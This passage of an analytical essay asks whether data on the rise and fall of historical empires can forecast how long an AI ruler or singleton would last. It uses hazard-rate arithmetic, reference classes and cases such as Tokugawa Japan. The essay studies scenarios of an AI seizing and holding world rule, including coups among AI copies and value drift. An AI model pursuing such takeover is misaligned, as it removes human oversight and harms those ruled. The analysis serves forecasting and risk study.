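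The population figures give less support to the idea of steady unification. The effective number by population fell to about 5 around AD 100, when Han China and Rome governed a large share of humanity. It fell to about 5 again after 1800, but by 1995 it had risen to 15, making the world about three times as divided by this measure as in AD 100. The long downward trend mostly reflects changes before AD 100, and the curve fits the population data noticeably worse than the land data.

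Past growth in territory also depended partly on sparsely populated land. Empires often broke size records by claiming desert, steppe and tundra, but states have now claimed nearly all such land outside Antarctica. Taagepera concludes that any future record on Earth would require taking over other states or merging with them, which is usually much harder than claiming land where few people live.

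The growth was also uneven. Taagepera finds jumps around 3000 BC, when the first states formed, and around 600 BC, when Persian rulers learned to delegate power to governors without losing control of them. He tentatively adds a third after 1600, with the compass and later the telegraph. If inventions in communication and government cause such jumps, we can't predict the next one from a smooth curve. AI could bring it much earlier than the year 4000, or not at all. Taagepera considers all such forecasts highly speculative until someone explains the trend with a model of its causes.

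### Carneiro and other forecasts of a world state

Robert Carneiro, an anthropologist at the American Museum of Natural History, argues in the 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State* that states first formed where people who lost a war had nowhere to go. In the Amazon, defeated villagers could move and farm just as well elsewhere in the forest. In the narrow river valleys of coastal Peru, with desert on both sides, the defeated had to stay and submit. The winners gradually combined villages into chiefdoms and chiefdoms into kingdoms.

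Carneiro also explains why such unions often broke up. The paramount chief of Coosa, in what is now Georgia, left the lesser chiefs he had conquered in charge of their own people, and one of them stopped paying tribute. In Virginia, Powhatan replaced his lesser chiefs with his brothers and sons, who were more likely to be loyal. Carneiro's theory explains quite well why early states grew in some places and not others. It doesn't imply that growth must continue until one state is left, since several strong states can share an enclosed area if none can conquer the rest.

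Carneiro estimated that the number of independent political units in the world peaked at about half a million around 1500 BC. By the time of his lecture, it had fallen to 193. He thought this trend would end in the political unification of the world. Taagepera notes that Carneiro had predicted in an earlier article that this would happen around 2300.

The predicted date of a single world state depends heavily on which curve a forecaster draws. If the number of political units fell by the same percentage every year, the two figures in Carneiro's lecture would give a date around 4350. A straight line through the same figures would have reached one state in about 2006. Carneiro also counts every state equally, so a small island becoming independent reverses his trend as much as a large country splitting in two.

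Other forecasters have produced equally varied dates. Louis Marano expected one empire to cover all the land by about 3500. Raoul Naroll put the chance of a world state by 2200 at 50%, and assumed that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union broke up 24 years later, and no state since has been as large. In 2024, Taagepera and Nemčok calculated a date of 4600, so these forecasts span 2,400 years. The forecasters agree that polities have become larger and fewer over the long run, but quoting just one of their dates makes the method look far more precise than it is.

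### Two opposite lessons from the same measurements

Taagepera's measurements support both the claim that empires die and the claim that the world is uniting. According to Ciliberti, Arbesman took his 41 empires from Taagepera's early work. Taagepera used the same tables, with later data added, to project a single polity around the year 4000. So a writer who cites Arbesman to argue that an AI ruler would not last is relying on much of the same data as an opponent who cites Taagepera's trend to argue that it would.

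The two findings are compatible. The effective number depends on how land is divided, regardless of who holds it, so it can keep falling even though every empire breaks up. The Mongol Empire was more than twice as large as the Caliphate, and the British Empire was larger still, but none of them lasted. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* (2007) also describes large polities repeatedly rising and falling while the long-term trend is towards larger ones.

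Measurement errors can affect both claims, however. In doubtful cases, Taagepera favours the larger or more durable entity, which tends to make polities look bigger and longer-lived than a stricter rule would. That would lower the effective number and lengthen the durations. The two findings are therefore not independent evidence, and a mistake in the atlases could mislead both sides.

*A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner, 2026) uses these measurements to argue that empires decline for internal reasons. It fits one equation to the territory of 14 empires, with the data for ten of them taken mostly from Taagepera's tables. In it, an empire's yearly growth rate is r(1 − e^(αt)), where *t* is the number of years after its peak and is negative before it. Growth slows as the peak approaches, stops there, and then turns into an accelerating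 decline. The paper attributes this pattern to an exponentially growing burden of administration and coordination, which it calls the chronophage, or time-eater, and presents its account as a mathematical version of Tainter's theory.

The curves fit fairly well, but this is weak evidence for the theory. Roman and colleagues left out Rome, Byzantium and the Ottomans because their long histories did not meet the model's assumptions, such as easy early growth or a consistent set of institutions. They also smoothed some sudden losses, including the Mongol Empire's drop from 24 to 11 million square kilometres between 1309 and 1310. A flexible curve with one peak will usually fit empires that rose and fell once, whatever caused the fall.

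The fitted values are also hard to interpret as administrative burdens. For Britain, the burden grows by about 7% a year, which is close to the growth rate of the Colonial Service, from about 1,000 officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954. But for the Islamic Caliphate the burden would take about 1,300 years to double, and for Imperial Japan it would multiply nearly 3,000-fold in a single year, faster than any bureaucracy grows. Japan lost its empire because it lost a war, and the equation has no separate term for military defeat.

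Two datasets again disagree about whether China's empire fell. Taagepera counts China as one continuous polity from the Manchu dynasty to the People's Republic, with 9.7 million square kilometres in 1950. Roman and colleagues follow his figures up to 1920, but for 1949 and 1979 they count only the land the Republic of China governed from Taiwan, so China loses nearly all its territory in their data.

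## How far past empires can inform a forecast about AI

Better maps and longer lists might settle some of these disagreements, but no past empire was like the AI ruler that forecasters ask about. Even the British Empire, the largest so far, covered only 35 million of the 133 million square kilometres of land outside Antarctica, by Taagepera's figures.

### Rulers unlike any on record

No past ruler governed the whole world without outside rivals or filled an army with copies of itself, as an AI singleton might. A future dictator could also design the population to approve of the regime, as MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes. Such a dictator wouldn't need to watch citizens who were certain never to rebel.

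Data on empires can't directly show what effect these differences would have. They can show, for example, whether larger empires outlast smaller ones, and Taagepera found no sign that durability depends on size. But every empire in the data had neighbours.

Without a good base rate, a forecaster should be less certain that an AI ruler would last or that it would fall. Its hazard rate could be a thousandth of Rome's or ten times as high.

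A comparison can be useful even when the two things differ a lot. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Critics of the analogy often object that AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect and largely in private hands. Hatz replies that finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. Comparing an AI ruler with the Aztec empire can't supply a probability, but it can similarly help forecasters by prompting them to ask who could do to the AI what the Spanish did to the Aztecs.

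### Choosing a reference class

Judging by Ciliberti's empires, a new regime has a 71% chance of lasting a century. Other reference classes give very different answers. About half of the American public companies studied by Daepp and colleagues disappeared within ten years. At that rate, the chance of lasting a century is about 1 in 1,000. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which would make the chance 99.99%.

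A forecaster should prefer a reference class whose members end for reasons that could also end an AI ruler, and no class fits well. Comparisons with companies and with species are both defensible, because companies build AI and a population of self-copying programs would resemble a species in some ways. But most of the companies in that comparison disappeared because other companies bought or merged with them, and nobody could buy a singleton (a single ruler with no rivals). A species has no government to overthrow and can survive the death of every individual now alive.

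Several religions have outlasted every empire that adopted them, though countless forgotten sects did not. Those that last tend to change. Francis of Assisi's followers vowed radical poverty in the early 1200s, but within a few generations much of the order had houses, libraries and influence at court. Puritans founded Harvard in 1636 largely to train ministers. Both the order and the university still exist, but they would surprise their founders. If an AI ruler followed this pattern, its organisation might last for centuries while its values drifted.

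People who fear an AI takeover often cite colonial conquests rather than imperial decline. Cortés and Pizarro each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards, helped by local allies, disease and, in Peru, a civil war. These conquests show that a small force can seize a much larger society, but not how often such attempts succeed. Others failed, such as Pánfilo de Narváez's 1528 expedition into Florida, which only four of about 300 men survived.

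In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, thinks that earlier automation, which economists usually compare with AI, may be the wrong guide. AI automates thinking instead of physical work, can perform a very wide range of tasks, spreads worldwide as software and matters to national security. He explores an unlikely but catastrophic scenario in which the people who control AI no longer need anyone else's labour and dismantle democracy. He thinks the closest precedent for this would be "the cultural devastation of indigenous societies by colonialism".

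Carvalho's comparison is about what happens to the people under a new power more than how long that power lasts. Spain lost Mexico after 300 years, but the Aztec state never came back. Aboriginal Australians did not recover most of their land when Australia became independent of Britain. An AI ruler could likewise do permanent damage even if it fell within fifty years, so the fall of the colonial empires is little comfort to anyone worried about that damage.

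### How decision makers misuse history

People tend to choose the precedent they already know. As RealClearWorld's *What If We Are Wrong?* (2021) recounts, the historian Ernest May argued in 1973 that makers of American foreign policy "ordinarily use history badly", usually by drawing simple parallels with recent events. According to Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, May found that they seized on the first parallel that came to mind and ignored evidence against it. As a result, they avoided the previous generation's mistakes with policies that no longer made sense.

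Rome is the fallen empire that most Western readers think of first, even though it isn't recent. Few would think of Tufan, a Tibetan empire that, according to Taagepera, spent 580 years at more than half its largest size.

Officials may also choose a policy and then look for a precedent. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, likens this to Andrew Lang's joke that politicians use statistics as a drunkard uses a lamppost, for support rather than illumination.

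Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues that analogies also shape leaders' decisions. He used interviews and declassified documents to study how American leaders chose to fight in Vietnam in 1965, and concluded that three analogies could account for their choices: the Korean War, the Munich agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. This may overstate the role of analogies, because President Johnson also feared that voters would punish him for losing South Vietnam to communism.

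E-International Relations summarises Khong as saying that leaders use analogies to define a situation, judge the stakes, find possible policies and weigh their dangers and morality. Someone who compares an AI ruler to Rome may, without noticing, define the AI as a kind of emperor, put the stakes at a few centuries of bad government, and make waiting for it to fall look like a reasonable policy.

Experts rarely give up a favourite lesson. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on world affairs. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), their accuracy depended much more on their style of thinking than on their politics or optimism. Experts who drew on many ideas, whom Tetlock called "foxes", did better than "hedgehogs", who confidently applied one grand theory to everything.

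Tetlock also found that when forecasts failed, many experts defended their theories by saying that the event had almost happened or would still happen. Someone who predicts the fall of an AI ruler without giving a date can always say that it will still happen. People who expect AI rule to last can similarly blame any failure on alignment not having been solved properly. Tetlock's experts mostly forecast events a few years ahead, so his results don't directly measure skill at forecasting over a million years, but there's no reason to expect that skill to be better.

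### What removing causes would do

The two camps agree that AI might remove some causes of decline, and simple arithmetic can show where they part. If the 298-year mean lifespan reflects a constant risk, that risk is 1/298, or about 0.34% a year. Suppose this is the sum of separate risks, such as invasion, disputed succession and disease, each of which can end an empire by itself. If an AI ruler removes a share *f* of the total and nothing else changes, its mean lifespan in years is:

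298 / (1 − f)

| Share of the hazard removed | Mean lifespan in years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 298 | 3.5% |
| 50% | 596 | 19% |
| 80% | 1,490 | 51% |
| 99% | 29,800 | 97% |
| 99.97% | About 1 million | 99.9% |

Removing 80% of the danger would be a major achievement, but it would make the ruler last only five times as long. To last a trillion years on average, the ruler would have to remove all but about three parts in ten billion of the danger.

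When risks add up like this, a ruler's expected lifespan depends on the risks that remain. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that puts the risk from natural catastrophes at 1 in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million per year. A ruler exposed only to that risk would last a million years on average. An AI ruler might be safer than that, but a forecast that it will last a million years still requires all its other risks to be very small.

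Nobody knows how large *f* would be. Ciliberti's lifespans show when empires ended but not why. Counting how many fell to invaders wouldn't be enough to determine *f* either, because some of those empires were already breaking up and would soon have ended anyway.

The arithmetic changes if an empire falls only when several things go wrong together, as many historians think Rome did. Suppose a fall requires an invasion and a civil war in the same decade, each happens in 18% of decades, and neither makes the other more likely. Both then happen in about 3.2% of decades, so the mean lifespan is 309 years, close to the real figure. If the ruler cuts each risk to a tenth, the mean rises to about 31,000 years, compared with 2,980 if the risks added up. If the ruler abolishes invasion, this kind of fall can't happen.

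But other combinations, such as civil war and famine, might also be fatal. If five combinations were equally likely and three included invasion, abolishing invasion would remove 60% of the hazard and raise the mean to only 745 years. The fall of the Qin suggests that at least one fatal combination doesn't need a foreign conqueror.

An AI ruler would also face new dangers, such as hackers or a hidden flaw in its software. If these add a yearly hazard of *g*, the mean lifespan becomes:

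1 / ((1 − f)/298 + g)

If 99% of the old hazard were gone, the ruler would last 29,800 years on average, but a new hazard of 0.1% a year would reduce that to about 970. With a new hazard of 1% a year, the average would be no more than 100 years even if the ruler had removed every old hazard.

A government staffed by copies of one AI could be especially vulnerable to shared flaws. Suppose 1,000 human commanders each have a 1% chance of turning against the ruler this year, and a coup needs half of them. If they decide independently, the coup has almost no chance. Real officers influence each other, which is partly why coups succeed. If the commanders are copies of one AI, and whatever turns one of them turns them all, the chance is 1%.

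AI's faster thinking could also speed up the social and technological changes that cause wars and shifts of power, as Finnveden and colleagues point out in their work for Forethought. If history ran ten times faster and nothing else changed, a mean lifespan of 298 years would shrink to about 30. They see this as a reason for people in power to make their institutions more stable soon after AGI arrives.

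People who say that AI rule will end simply because empires did in effect set *f* to zero. Hanson assumes less, because he largely discounts invasion, one of the ten causes he considered. If all ten causes contributed equally, removing invasion would raise the mean lifespan from 298 years to 331.

Finnveden and colleagues' argument requires *f* to be extremely close to 1, or the remaining causes to be harmless without the ones AI removes. It also requires *g* to be tiny, or at least to keep falling as the ruler learns. They admit they have no argument that identifies and rules out every source of drift in an AI's values. This matters little for a forecast of a few centuries but a great deal for one of a million years, because a single overlooked risk of 1 in 10,000 per year would limit the mean lifespan to 10,000 years.

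### Why a one-year takeover doesn't imply a three-year reign

A forecaster might rely on a statistical pattern to avoid arguing about causes. In his early work, Taagepera found that large polities typically lasted about three times as long as they took to rise, with ratios from 0.5 to 15. If the same pattern held for AI, one that took over the world in one year would rule for about three years, with a range of six months to 15 years.

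Taagepera later replaced this ratio with his square-root formula, which gives 25 years for the same takeover. Both rules predict that a polity that takes about 69 years to rise will last about 208 years. Their predictions differ eightfold for a one-year rise, which is far outside the range he trusted. Even closer to the middle of that range, neither rule is reliable for a single case. His figures for the Mongol Empire imply that it took about 42 years to rise and lasted about 86, while the ratio predicts 126 years and the formula predicts 162.

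Neither rule explains why fast-growing empires tended to break up sooner, either. One plausible reason is that quick conquerors left local rulers and armies in place and depended on one commander. An AI that won by getting existing governments to submit might have the same weakness, but one that replaced their armies with its own machines might not. The three-year figure therefore shouldn't count as a forecast, because it comes from applying one abandoned rule where it was never tested.

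### The closest partial cases

No past ruler was a singleton, but a few had something in common with one. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603, came fairly close to having no outside rivals. They had defeated their main domestic enemies, and in the 1630s they severely restricted foreign trade and travel. No foreign power tried to conquer Japan for more than two centuries.

The shogunate fell in 1868, after 265 years. That is longer than most of Ciliberti's empires lasted but shorter than their mean, so the absence of foreign wars did not make the shogunate exceptionally long-lived. It may still have prolonged the regime, since nobody knows how long the shogunate would have lasted with hostile neighbours.

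The shogunate's fall also seems to have resulted from foreign and domestic causes together. The American fleet that arrived in 1853 exposed its weakness, but Japanese lords overthrew it, using lands and armies that the shoguns had let them keep. Finnveden and colleagues could reasonably reply that a singleton would face neither foreign fleets nor independent lords. Japan still had rivals during its isolation, and they kept improving their weapons. Carvalho notes that after the shogunate fell, even the most skilled swordsmen in the world were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles.

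Tokugawa Japan is better evidence about whether a ruler can hold back technology. Its suppression of guns lasted until armed outsiders arrived. A singleton would face no such outsiders, so the Japanese case supports the idea that it could slow or stop progress if it wanted to.

Isolation doesn't seem to explain why Taagepera's longest-lived polities lasted so long. Egypt, which had deserts on both sides, had two empires that each lasted about 500 years by his measure. But Iran under the Parthians and Sassanids, which he counts as one polity, lasted about 700 years and spent much of that time fighting Rome. Elam, in what is now south-western Iran, may have lasted 1,100 years, but its records are poor.

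The United States is a different partial case. It had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but did not use them to conquer everyone else. Hatz describes how influential Americans seriously considered giving up the monopoly to an international organisation, though the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Meanwhile, Soviet spies had undermined the secrecy of the bomb project. From this, the philosopher Toby Ord infers that rival AI teams would probably stay close behind a leader too. The American monopoly is good evidence that a large technological lead can be brief and that its owner may not try to rule the world. But AI might widen a lead by designing better AI, which bombs can't do.

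Biology offers the closest comparisons to a government staffed by copies of an AI. Nearly all the cells in a human body carry the same genes and cooperate, but some mutate and form cancers. Error correction could prevent most accidental changes of that kind in an AI's copies, but it wouldn't remove a weakness that every copy shared from the start. In the 1840s much of Ireland depended on one variety of potato, grown as genetic copies, and a single disease ruined the crop across the country.

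### Checks for an argument from empires to AI

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *History and Foreign Policy* (2016) recommends using an analogy to start an inquiry, not to end one, and comparing several cases. It warns that the differences between two historical situations almost always outnumber the similarities. For arguments from empires to AI, some useful checks are:

- State what would have to end, such as the ruler's control or its values, and by when.
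- Choose the past cases before looking at how they ended, and include those that haven't ended.
- Repeat the forecast with another reasonable reference class. If the answer moves from 71% to 0.1%, report both figures.
- For each cause of past falls, ask whether an AI ruler would have whatever that cause acts on. A disputed succession needs a successor, for example.
- Say whether the causes work separately or only together, and estimate the risk left after AI has removed some of them.
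- Add the dangers that only an AI ruler would face, especially any that could affect every copy at once.
- Try to use the same precedent to argue for the opposite forecast. If that is easy, the precedent isn't doing much of the work.
- Write down in advance what evidence would change the forecast.
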